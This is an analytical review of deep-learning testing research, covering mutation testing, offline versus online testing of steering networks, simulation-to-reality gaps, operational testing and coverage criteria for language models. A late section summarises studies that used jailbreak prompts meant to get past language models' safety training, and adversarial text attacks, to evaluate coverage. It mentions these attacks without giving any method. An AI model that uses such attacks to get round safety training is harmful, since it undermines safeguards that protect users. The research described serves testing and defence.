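A developer with a real fault also lacks the undamaged networks that make a mutant detectable. If wrong labels have reduced a classifier's accuracy from 98.5% to 97%, DeepCrime can detect the loss by comparing 20 damaged networks with 20 undamaged ones. The developer has only the network with 97% accuracy and may consider it good. The mutation score therefore measures whether the tests could reveal a difference between damaged and undamaged networks, which is easier than recognising a fault with nothing to compare it to.

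Some evidence links mutation scores to errors. According to Kim and colleagues, *TEASMA* found that, of the scores it compared, DeepMutation's class-based score correlated most strongly with the share of faults detected. But these "faults" were groups of similar mispredictions that nobody had traced to mistakes in development.

Researchers also use mutants to judge other test criteria, as in the critique of NLC. If coverage measured the same quality as the mutation score, the two should rise and fall together. Vekariya and colleagues found a weak correlation between the mutation score and distance surprise coverage, but they compared mutants rather than test suites, so their result does not settle whether the two measure the same quality. They knew of no earlier study of this relationship.

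### The cost of retraining

The more realistic mutants also take much more computing time. Ahmed and Makedonski cite an experiment in which DeepCrime took more than 123 hours to generate and analyse mutants of LeNet-5, which normally trains in minutes. Kim and colleagues designed MuFF to avoid retraining. It multiplies some of a trained network's weights by (1 − λ), where λ is between 0 and 1, so a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.6 if λ is 0.25. It searches for values of λ just large enough for the damage to be detectable on the training data, and keeps creating mutants until their average accuracy is stable.

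To evaluate the mutants, Kim and colleagues compared each original test set with a weaker one. For classifiers, they made the weaker set by removing inputs on which the network had low confidence. They then calculated

sensitivity = (score of the original set − score of the weaker set) / (score of the original set)

A sensitivity of 0% means the mutants cannot distinguish the two test sets, and 100% means the weaker set detects none of the mutants that the original set detects. The table gives the time to generate one mutant and the average sensitivity.

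| Task | DeepMutation++ | MuFF | DeepCrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 13 seconds, 20% | 204 seconds, 100% | 1,212 seconds, 85% |
| Speaker recognition | 19 seconds, 7% | 255 seconds, 92% | 18,549 seconds, 47% |
| Direction of gaze | 14 seconds, 1% | 170 seconds, 29% | 22,445 seconds, 26% |
| Steering angle | 44 seconds, 40% | 726 seconds, 89% | 39,976 seconds, 50% |

On average, MuFF was 61 times faster than DeepCrime, and its sensitivity was 25 percentage points higher. MuFF's design makes high sensitivity likely, because slight damage to a network first changes its answers on inputs near a decision boundary, which are often the low-confidence inputs missing from the weaker test set. The result shows that MuFF's mutants can reveal this weakness, but it doesn't show that they resemble developers' faults. Ahmed and colleagues left MuFF out of their comparison with real faults.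 Kim and colleagues found that its mutants' activations differed clearly from those of DeepCrime's mutants, so evidence that DeepCrime's mutants are realistic may not apply to MuFF.

Ahmed and Makedonski tried to reduce the cost by generating fewer DeepCrime mutants. They rated each mutant by its overlap with a real fault and by its resistance to detection:

resistance = (1 − mutant's average detection probability) × (1 − average share of all mutants detected by the tests that detect this one)

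If a mutant's average detection probability is 0.1 and the tests that detect it also detect 30% of all mutants on average, its resistance is (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. Hard-to-detect mutants were not consistently more or less realistic than others, so selecting for one quality doesn't reliably produce the other.

The researchers used the 62 faults from CleanML, DeepFD and DeepLocalize to select operator settings for which at least a quarter of the mutants scored at or above the median on both resistance and overlap. They then applied the selection to the 24 faults from Defects4ML, which they had kept separate. The number of mutants fell by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, which avoids about 13,700 training runs at five runs per mutant. Median resistance and overlap hardly changed, and the share of mutants that did well on both rose from 22.1% to 26.6%.

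The reduction is useful, but stable medians are weak evidence for the selection method, because deleting mutants at random would also leave the medians about the same. The benefit of choosing carefully is the rise of 4.5 percentage points. Ahmed and Makedonski also did not test whether the smaller set ranks test suites in the same order as the full set. A developer would need to know this before using the smaller set to compare tests.

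## Do test results predict failures of the working system?

Almost all the scores discussed so far describe a network on its own. A car manufacturer needs to know whether the car will leave its lane, which also depends on the speed, the road, the steering mechanism and the car's ability to recover from an error. A good score for the network is useful evidence about the car only if such scores correlate with how well the car drives. Researchers have tested for this correlation mostly with steering networks, in simulators and on small model cars.

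### Offline and online testing

In offline testing, the network receives recorded inputs and the tester compares each prediction with a label. For a steering network, the inputs are usually frames from a video of a human driving, and the label for each frame is the driver's steering angle. The network's prediction for one frame does not affect the next frame, because the video already exists.

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) contrasts offline testing with online testing, in which the network controls a car, usually a simulated one. If the network steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from further left, and the network has to respond to that view. The tester measures what the car did, such as how far it strayed from the centre of its lane.

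Suppose two networks each steer a car at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. A car that points 1° away from the direction of the lane drifts sideways by about 15 cm per second. One network errs by 1° to the left for one second and 1° to the right for the next, which brings its car back to the centre. The other always errs by 1° to the left, so its car is a metre off centre after seven seconds. The average size of the error is 1° in both cases, so an offline test gives both networks the same score.

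A real network would also receive images showing that the car was off-centre. If its training included recoveries, it might steer back. If not, the images would be unfamiliar and the network's errors could grow. Offline tests use situations an expert driver got into, while online tests use those the network's own driving led to. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this difference among the structural reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that offline tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover.

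### How often the results disagree

In the 2019 study, Ul Haq and colleagues ran two public steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, through 50 random scenarios in a commercial driving simulator. They called an offline result unacceptable if the average error was 2.5° or more, and an online result unacceptable if the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre.

The offline and online results disagreed in 44% of the scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In every disagreement, only the offline result was acceptable. In one scenario, each error was below 1°, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

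In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios that covered every pair of values for 32 settings, such as the weather and the type of road. They kept the two thresholds and explained that these match because an error of 2.5° at 30 km/h moves the car about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time.

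| Network | Both acceptable | Only offline acceptable | Only online acceptable | Neither acceptable | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

Across the three networks, 74 of the 76 drives with an unacceptable offline result (97%) also failed online. But the car failed in 83% of all drives, so a tester who always predicted failure would have been right nearly as often. An acceptable offline result was a poor predictor of success online, since 77% of the drives that had one still failed.

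Online tests can take up to 20 to 30 minutes per scenario, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions under which offline tests would be enough. Their best rule correctly predicted agreement between offline and online results in only 71% of cases. They had more success predicting disagreement for Autumn, whose offline and online results disagreed in 95% of scenarios on curved roads. A developer could use this rule to decide where to run online tests, but it did not hold for Chauffeur.

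### A replication with a different result

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated the 2019 experiment with a different design in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023) and found that offline and online results agreed in 83% to 100% of cases. They had two main objections to the original comparison. First, the labels came from the simulator's autopilot, which followed a different path from the network and therefore saw different images. Second, averaging over a whole drive can hide a burst of large errors. In a one-minute drive, a network that is off by 1° for 57 seconds and by 10° for the last three has an average error of only 1.45°.

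They therefore measured errors only in the three seconds before the car left the road. They labelled each image in that window with the label of the most similar-looking training image. They used a 1:16 scale model car on an 11-metre track, and a simulated copy of both. Each network had 18 drives that failed because the camera images were corrupted, for example with added fog or noise, and 18 failure-free scenarios, all from a single normal lap.

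| Network and car | Failures missed offline | False alarms offline | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulated | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 94% |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 100% |
| Autumn, physical | 2 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 83% |
| Chauffeur, physical | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 86% |

When they averaged errors over the whole simulated drive, as in the original study, the offline test missed 11 of 18 failures for Autumn and 9 of 18 for Chauffeur. (These are the counts in their table, and the percentages in their text differ.)

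Stocco and colleagues take the high agreement as support for offline testing. The agreement does show that large prediction errors usually come shortly before the car leaves the road. But a tester with only recorded video could not make this comparison, because testers can identify the three-second window only after the car has left the road, and the images in it come from the network's own driving. All the failing drives also had corrupted images and all the failure-free scenarios had clean ones, so a measure that reacted only to corruption would have agreed well too. The two studies are compatible, because the errors are often visible just before a failure, but an average over a recorded drive can hide them.

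### Newer driving networks

Codevilla, López and colleagues had already found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that two networks with identical offline error could drive very differently. They also found that better validation data and error measures made offline results considerably more informative.

More recent offline benchmarks follow this advice. They check whether the network's planned path would cause a collision or make enough progress, rather than only measuring its distance from the human driver's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results on NAVSIM, an offline benchmark of this kind, with results on Bench2Drive, in which the network drives in a simulator. For the eight methods with complete results on both, the rank correlation was 0.90, although some methods ranked differently on the two benchmarks.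 Because there were only eight methods, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.5 to 0.98.

Not all parts of the NAVSIM score correlated strongly with the online score. The correlation was 0.83 for progress along the route but only 0.45 for avoiding collisions. Very cautious methods did well offline but lost points online for driving slowly or running out of time. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved copies of a driving network and found that those with better offline collision scores tended to drive worse online. The paper suggests that this is because the other cars in its offline test follow their recorded paths, whereas real drivers react.

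These results show that a tester can't rely on an offline collision score to predict collisions. The online scores also penalise slowness, so the results don't show that safer networks crash more. Harder test data may help. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which uses more varied scenes, the network with the largest offline error also drove worst, but the order of two others was not consistent.

### Simulated and physical cars

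Results from online testing in a simulator can also differ from what happens in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator doesn't expose a failure that occurs in reality, from false alarms, when it produces failures that don't occur in reality. Experiments with small cars have found both.

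Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used the same kind of model car and simulated copy as their later replication. They trained each of three network designs twice, once on simulated laps and once on physical laps. In normal conditions, all six networks completed 50 laps without leaving the track. The predicted steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulated and physical cars, but the cars' positions on the track did, and the physical cars followed less smooth paths. A tester who looked only at the predictions would have missed these differences.

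They then corrupted the camera images in 19 ways, each at five strengths, which gave 285 settings across the three designs. They scored how badly each drive failed.

| | Same severity | Worse on the physical car | Worse in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images (285 settings) | 165 | 76 | 44 |
| Adversarial images (36 settings) | 20 | 0 | 16 |

The adversarial attack added a fixed pattern to every image. Stocco and colleagues suggest that it worked less well on the physical car because real images are noisier and more variable.

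They also examined 86 settings that the simulated car had completed without failing. The physical car failed in 25 of these, or 29%. Retesting only the 42 settings in which the simulated network was more uncertain than usual could have found 21 of the 25 failures. Simulation can therefore help a team choose physical tests even when its result is wrong.

However, each setting had only one lap in each environment, and the simulated and physical cars ran separately trained networks, so some of the disagreement could come from chance or from differences in training. Repeated laps would have shown how often the same car gives different results in the same setting.

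In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) repeated their drives and tried two intermediate kinds of test. In one, a physical car drove around a room while its driving software received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects blended in. They tested a network that steers from camera images and a conventional modular system that detects obstacles with a distance sensor. The table shows how many drives failed.

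| System and course | Full simulation | Physical car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Simulation gave false alarms for the camera network on one course and false confidence on another, so no simple correction would have fixed its results. The samples are small. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 (*p* = 0.008 by Fisher's exact test), but it could explain the difference between 4 of 8 and 0 of 8 (*p* = 0.08).

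The modular system completed all its simulated and physical drives when the team gave it the true positions of the obstacles, so its failures had come from sensing. The simulator had hidden them by supplying cleaner data. Mixed reality matched the physical results best, but it needs a car and a track, so a team can't run thousands of these tests in parallel.

In their 2026 review of 235 studies on the gap between simulation and the real world, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 76% proposed a way to reduce it. Only 61 studies used more than one kind of measure, such as sensor realism together with driving behaviour. They warn that reducing one discrepancy, for example by making simulated images more realistic, does not establish that simulated and physical tests will lead to the same verdict. Results from a model car may also not carry over to a full-size one.

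### Estimating the failure rate in use

Operational testing is a more direct way to predict performance in use. The tester draws a random sample of the inputs that the system receives in use, has people label them, and calculates the share that the network gets wrong. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to use a foreign company's network to classify scans as malignant or benign. The hospital's patients and scanners may differ from those in the training data, so the hospital needs its own estimate of the error rate. Scans are easy to collect, but some labels require a biopsy.

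A random sample supports a statement about probability even if it contains no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that 1,000 independent cases all succeed is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For *n* cases, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

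This holds only if the cases are independent, come from real use, and the conditions of use stay the same afterwards. A thousand consecutive video frames at 20 frames per second cover just 50 seconds of one drive, so they provide far less evidence than 1,000 separate cases. If the hospital buys a new scanner or installs a new version of the network, it needs a new sample.

To put an upper limit on how often a car fails, testers have to sample whole trips or distances driven, because a sample of images only gives a limit on the rate of mispredictions. Serious failures are so rare that sampling enough driving soon becomes impractical. To show that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million km, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million km without a fatal crash. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise write that matching human drivers' fatality rate with statistical confidence would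 take hundreds of millions of kilometres.

A coverage score cannot show how often a network will fail. Even if a test suite covers 90% of the network's neurons, that figure does not account for how often each situation occurs in use. Coverage is meant to help testers find unusual cases, which random samples usually miss, but testers still have to estimate separately how common those cases are.

Li and colleagues try to reduce the number of labels that operational testing requires. Their method builds on stratified sampling, which divides the inputs into groups and samples each one separately. It relies on a standard formula:

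total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the group averages

Suppose a network is confident about 80% of images and gets 1% of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 20% and gets 30% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 6.8%, and the variance of a single result is 0.063, of which 0.050 is within the groups and 0.013 is between them. If the tester samples each group in proportion to its size, the between-group part is removed, and the same precision takes about 21% fewer labels than simple random sampling. If the tester instead takes slightly more than half the sample from the unsure group and weights the results to correct for this, it takes about 54% fewer.

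A network's confidence becomes unreliable when the new data differ from the training data, which is when a hospital most needs the test. Li and colleagues found that grouping by confidence worked much worse in this situation, so they use the activations in the last hidden layer instead. Like *k*-multisection coverage, their method divides each neuron's range into sections, but it chooses a sample that fills the sections in the same proportions as the full set of unlabelled inputs. In their experiments, this method needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling to reach the same precision.

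That saving may not carry over to other networks. In the 2026 comparison of selection methods by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, random selection estimated accuracy better than methods designed for the purpose. Also, a sample chosen to match the activations is not a simple random sample, so the 0.3% limit doesn't apply to it.

### Evidence from deployed systems

The experiments described above use simulators, model cars and recorded data, not incidents recorded in a product in service. The Hyundai labelling study involved an industrial network but measured its performance on images, and the evaluation of run-time monitors counted simulated crashes. The experiments therefore do not show whether products with higher coverage, surprise or mutation scores have fewer incidents. Guo and colleagues list practical deployment among the open challenges for coverage-guided testing.

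To find out, researchers would need pre-release test scores for many versions of a product, along with each version's incidents and distance driven. Someone would have to investigate the incidents to separate the network's failures from those with other causes, such as a worn actuator. The analysis would also have to include ordinary test accuracy and the size of each test suite, because a coverage score is useful only if it predicts something that these simpler figures don't.

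The study would need a lot of data. If one version had one incident per million km and another had two, each would have to drive about 24 million km to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. The study would also need many versions, probably from several manufacturers, because any two would differ in much more than their test scores. Counting milder events, such as a driver taking over the steering, would reduce the distance required, but researchers would first have to show that those events correlate with crashes.

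## How mature are the field's methods and tools?

Neural network testing is only partly mature. In a mature field of testing, research groups share realistic benchmarks and get similar results when they repeat each other's experiments, and developers have tools that work without repairs and use them on current models. Groups have repeated several important experiments on neural network testing, and a recent tool brings many of the test criteria together. But most experiments still use small image classifiers, and interviews suggest that developers rarely use the methods. Coverage for large language models is at an even earlier stage, because researchers have not agreed on what to measure.

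### Small, old benchmarks

Of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues surveyed in 2025, 64 use the MNIST dataset, 48 use CIFAR-10 and 50 test a version of LeNet. MNIST and LeNet-5 date from 1998. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), while the smallest version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, has 7 billion, more than 100,000 times as many. CIFAR-10 dates from 2009. Each of its photographs contains 3,072 numbers, while a 12-megapixel photograph contains about 36 million.

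Small networks are useful for research because they can be trained many times. Weiss and Tonella trained 100 networks for each dataset, and DeepCrime trains 20 copies of every mutant, which would require far too much computation with a large model. Familiar datasets also make papers easier to compare.

But these benchmarks have also weakened the evidence. Digit classifiers make so few natural errors that many researchers study adversarial ones instead. Results on small images may not carry over to larger ones. For example, surprise coverage tracked errors closely on MNIST but not on ImageNet.

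To compare two criteria fairly, researchers need a benchmark that includes, besides a shared dataset, the same trained networks, the same test suites, a list of known errors or faults, and an agreed measure of success. The public collections of real faults can't yet provide such a benchmark, because few of their faults faithfully reproduce what developers reported.

### Many ways to evaluate a criterion

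Guo and colleagues found that evaluation practices vary widely. The main designs expect different things of a good criterion, and each has a weakness:

| What researchers do | What a good criterion should do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add adversarial inputs to a test suite | Rise | Adding any inputs tends to raise coverage |
| Vary the share of errors in suites of equal size | Rise with the share of errors | The errors usually come from attacks |
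| Replace varied inputs with altered copies of a few | Fall | Researchers assume which suite is more varied |
| Remove whole classes of input | Fall | Counting the predicted classes is easier |
| Plant faults in the network | Be higher for suites that detect more faults | Planted faults may not resemble real ones |
| Let the criterion guide a generator | Lead to more errors than the same search without it | Many studies leave out that comparison |

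How well a criterion performs can depend on the study's design. For example, neuron coverage closely follows the number of classes in a test suite but is almost useless as an indicator of errors. A paper that reports only one of these results can make neuron coverage look good or worthless.

Groups have nonetheless checked each other's work, which is a good sign. Several independently found that neuron coverage is a poor guide to errors. Positive results have been less consistent. DeepGini did better than distance surprise on film reviews in one study and much worse in another. The correlation between *k*-multisection coverage and errors changed sign when one team revised its own study. Until researchers use common code, it will be hard to tell whether such a reversal comes from the criterion or the program that calculates it.

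### A common tool

Kao and colleagues built ADEPT because the existing code for test criteria was scattered and often didn't run. Some criteria had no public code, and the code for others depended on broken packages or was complicated to set up. ADEPT calculates neuron coverage and its main variants, both forms of surprise adequacy, input distribution coverage, decision boundary coverage, and mutation scores with faults planted before or after training.

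The program stores intermediate results, such as each neuron's range on the training data, so users don't have to recalculate them for every test suite. It also records how long each calculation took. This should make it much easier to compare criteria on the same network and data.

The ADEPT paper describes the software and reports no experiment on which criterion is best. ADEPT leaves out NeuraL Coverage and the condition-decision criteria. It accepts only networks built with Keras, and users must supply their own trained autoencoder to measure input distribution coverage. Many current models use PyTorch instead, and a team that wanted to test language models in 2026 had to rewrite the criteria for it.

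### What developers do

The most detailed evidence about practice is in *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), for which Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners with at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations. They asked each one to decide whether the same imaginary network was ready for use. In the scenario, an intern had trained the network to recognise rooms as part of a system for blind people.

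The researchers had built problems into the task. The training images were polished photographs from the web, while users would take their own pictures at home. Some objects, such as televisions, appeared in only one class of room, so the network might have learned to recognise the object instead of the room.

Most participants began with the confusion matrix, a table of which classes the network mistakes for which. Many then tried other network designs or looked at the misclassified images. Only two said that differences between the training photographs and users' own pictures could make the network less robust. Three-quarters of the more experienced participants looked for hidden problems only when the interviewer prompted them.

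They also disagreed about when to stop testing. One wanted accuracy above 95% because blind people would rely on the system. Others left the decision to the client or compared the network with human performance. They used no techniques from the research literature except a few methods for explaining a network's answers. The only tool they mentioned was TensorBoard, which displays training progress.

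Balayn and colleagues attribute this to a lack of awareness, but awareness alone might not change much. You, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 developers from a range of fields for *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*. According to Kao and colleagues, these developers found testing tools hard to use because each worked differently and fitted poorly with their other tools, and some methods had no public code.

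An earlier study also found that teams mostly analysed test results with quantitative measures of performance, supplemented by their own experience. For *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) collected 87 survey responses and interviewed seven senior practitioners at well-known technology companies. A coverage score for a single network doesn't help with two other problems the teams had: testing one component separately from the others, and new versions of a model that could perform worse than old ones.

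*An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports similar habits, but it is a preliminary study based on interviews with four academic researchers, only one of whom mentioned industry experience. The participants used programs that track training, along with print statements and their own scripts. One had used Checklist, probably the research tool of that name for testing language models, but found its documentation full of jargon. Another complained that tutorials use clean "toy datasets", whereas real-world data are "really ugly".

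These studies are small, and an hour-long interview about an imaginary model may miss tools that people use at work. There is some industrial use, since Hyundai has tried using surprise to reduce labelling costs. Developers who don't use these tools aren't necessarily careless. Ignoring neuron coverage probably does little harm, because it predicts errors poorly, but overlooking a difference between training data and users' data can do serious harm.

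### Standards and training for testers

Coverage criteria appear in guidance for testers, such as the ISTQB syllabus, even though developers rarely use them. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 guide to testing AI-based systems, describes neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements, so a company can follow it without measuring coverage. The inclusion of a criterion in such documents shows that testers are expected to know the term, but it is not evidence that high coverage makes a system safer.

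### What counts as coverage in a language model?

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass them through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The model then generates its answer one token at a time. A neuron therefore has a separate activation for every token, and researchers must decide which ones to count.

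Three groups have made three different choices:

- Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, mainly use the activation on the last token of the prompt.
- Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, count a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds the threshold at any step while the model writes its answer.
- Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, average the activation over all the tokens of the input.

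If a neuron has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on a three-token prompt and the threshold is 0.75, the first method counts it as covered because the last activation is 0.9, but the third doesn't because the average is 0.4. The second method can count a neuron that becomes active only during the answer, which the first would miss. All three groups report a form of neuron coverage, but their scores aren't comparable.

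Storage is another obstacle. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal activations for 8,000 queries. They estimated that these queries amounted to 0.0002% of the training data, so storing activations for all of it would take about 2.6 million terabytes. They therefore ruled out the criteria that depend on the training data, including surprise coverage, one of the more promising options for image classifiers, and the criteria based on each neuron's range, such as *k*-multisection coverage. Using a sample of the training data would take less storage, but Zhou and colleagues warn that it might make the criteria less effective.

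Ren and colleagues could use the range-based criteria because they used training sets of manageable size to adapt existing models to specific tasks, such as classifying news articles. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparably small training set.

### Does coverage reveal a language model's errors?

Ren and colleagues made a comparison that many studies of images lacked. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that the model still classified correctly or 5,000 that an attack had altered to make the model misclassify them. The alterations were small, such as changing "medicine" to "medicwne". If coverage responds to errors, it should rise much more with the second group.

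Successful attacks raised coverage hardly more than harmless alterations did. In BERT-type models, which read text but don't write it, boundary coverage rose by 19.8 percentage points with successful attacks and 19.3 with harmless alterations. Across all criteria and model types, Ren and colleagues report an average difference of 0.32% in their summary and 0.28% in their detailed results, but the values in their table average about 0.23 percentage points. Many of the differences were statistically significant but too small to help a tester, and they may be partly due to the attacks making larger changes to the text.

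The studies of image classifiers had not settled whether coverage responds to errors or only to the noise an attack adds. For the criteria and language models that Ren and colleagues tested, nearly all the increase in coverage came from adding altered text. They did not test surprise coverage.

Coverage did better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared three sets: real texts, altered copies of a small sample, and a smaller set of such copies. They expected coverage to fall in that order, and by their own count it did in 44 of the 55 cases in their tables. Ten-section coverage gave the expected order every time, although Yuan and colleagues had found that it ranked noisy copies of photographs far above real ones. NLC did worst. In another test, coverage usually rose when a test suite contained two classes instead of one, as neuron coverage had for image classifiers.

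When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide how they generated test inputs, the number of successful adversarial examples increased by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. Either gain is small compared with the computing resources needed to record activations in a large model.

### New criteria for language models

Xie and colleagues designed nine criteria for language models. Four measure attention. An attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, produces a long list of numbers, so each criterion reduces the list to one number, either the mean, the variance or one of two measures of shape. It then divides the range of that number into *k* sections and counts how many the tests reach. Three other criteria count active neurons over time, and two measure how uncertain the model is about the next token.

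Their most useful experiment isolates what coverage adds by comparing two ways to choose which altered prompts to keep, one guided by coverage and one random. On a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave a wrong or otherwise unacceptable answer to 86% of the prompts when the best neuron criterion guided the search, and to 60% when the choice was random. Over all four datasets, the success rate for the same model averaged 76% with the new criteria and 57% with the competing methods. For Vicuna, another language model, the averages were 49% and 43%.

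This is better evidence for coverage guidance than most studies of image classifiers provide, but some of the reported errors may be false. The program altered prompts by deleting, inserting and swapping words, which can change a question's correct answer or make it meaningless. Garbled prompts may also produce unusual activations, so coverage guidance could select them for the same reason it selects some invalid images. Other language models judged the answers, adding their own errors. The experiment should be repeated with people checking that the altered prompts still make sense.

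Coverage under the best neuron criterion also had little room to rise, because test prompts from a single category of questions already covered 83% to 91% of neurons in the three models.

Zhou and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary queries and replaced 500 of them with prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Neuron coverage rose by 5% to 18% in the attention layers, depending on the model, but barely changed in the feed-forward layers. They conclude that neuron coverage and top-*k* coverage work relatively well for language models.

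That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The attack prompts had unusual wording as well as a harmful purpose, and the experiment did not include harmless prompts with equally unusual wording, so the wording may have affected coverage. Zhou and colleagues also set a different neuron coverage threshold for each of the four models, from 0.1 to 50, which makes it hard to know what threshold to use for another model. They trained a detector that used activations to separate attack prompts from ordinary ones with 93.6% accuracy on average, but recognising an attack is a different task from judging whether a test suite is thorough.

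*RACC* (2026) bases its coverage criteria on directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to safety concepts, rather than on single neurons. Earlier research had found such directions and shown that they apply to new inputs. This could make coverage gaps easier to interpret, because a missing safety concept tells a tester more than an inactive neuron does. According to the paper, very few other studies had designed coverage criteria specifically for language models.

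### How people test language models and agents

Zhou and colleagues write that testing of language models relies mainly on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a way to score the outputs. MMLU, for example, covers 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Running a benchmark doesn't require access to a model's activations, so outsiders can test a model they can reach only over the internet. The score is easy to interpret, but like accuracy on any fixed test set, it is weak evidence of how the model handles situations the questions don't cover.

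Many language models now work as agents, using a program to take actions such as searching files or running commands. This program, often called a harness, is ordinary code, so testers can measure its code coverage. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) did this for ten agent systems and found most of them undertested. In eight of the ten, tests ran a smaller share of the lines that depend on the language model than of the project's lines overall.

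Tests can cover all of an agent's code and still leave much of its behaviour untested, because the same code may open a file or delete one, depending on which command the model sends. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that no widely accepted standard exists for deciding when agent tests are sufficient. Teams instead use their own rules, such as an acceptable failure rate or a list of unusual cases. The paper suggests measuring which tools, sequences of actions and memory states the tests have exercised. Testers could then write the missing tests, such as one in which the agent must delete a file, but the suggestion still needs experiments.

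Coverage may also be useful for testing programs that language models write. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, 2026) measures how much of the written task description the tests cover, instead of how much of the code. If the description asks for a sorted list without duplicates and no test contains a duplicate, such a measure should reveal the omission. Test generation guided by prompt coverage found over 30% more faults than generation guided by code coverage. These faults were in the generated programs, so the result is not evidence about coverage of the network itself.

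### Which complaints from 2019 have researchers answered?

Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, listed the field's weaknesses two years after it began. They found that two inputs could achieve 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, at a threshold of zero, while many errors remained undiscovered. The table compares the weaknesses they listed with the state of the field in late 2026.

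| Complaint in 2019 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage is too coarse | Many finer criteria exist, but finer criteria don't reliably find more errors |
| Generating inputs takes too long | Newer programs alter many inputs in parallel and run much faster |
| Comparing networks misses shared errors and raises false alarms | Testers have more kinds of oracle, but all of them make mistakes |
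| Experiments use only small networks | Some criteria run on models with 27 billion parameters, but most experiments still use small networks |
| Criteria don't suit networks with attention | Criteria for attention exist, with little independent testing so far |

Researchers have dealt best with the engineering problems, especially speed. They have dealt less well with the complaint that coverage is too coarse, partly because finer criteria were the wrong goal. Sekhon and Fleming proposed a criterion that examines two neurons in one layer together with one in the next. Ten random digit images reached 8.9% coverage under this criterion, compared with 30.5% for neuron coverage. After a guided search with 550 inputs, coverage was 31% under their criterion and 98.5% for neuron coverage.

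They took the low scores as a strength, since random inputs should not easily satisfy a good criterion. But a criterion can also be hard to satisfy because it lists many combinations unrelated to errors. The search reported errors for 483 of the 550 inputs, but it also targeted disagreements between networks, so the errors can't be attributed to the new criterion.
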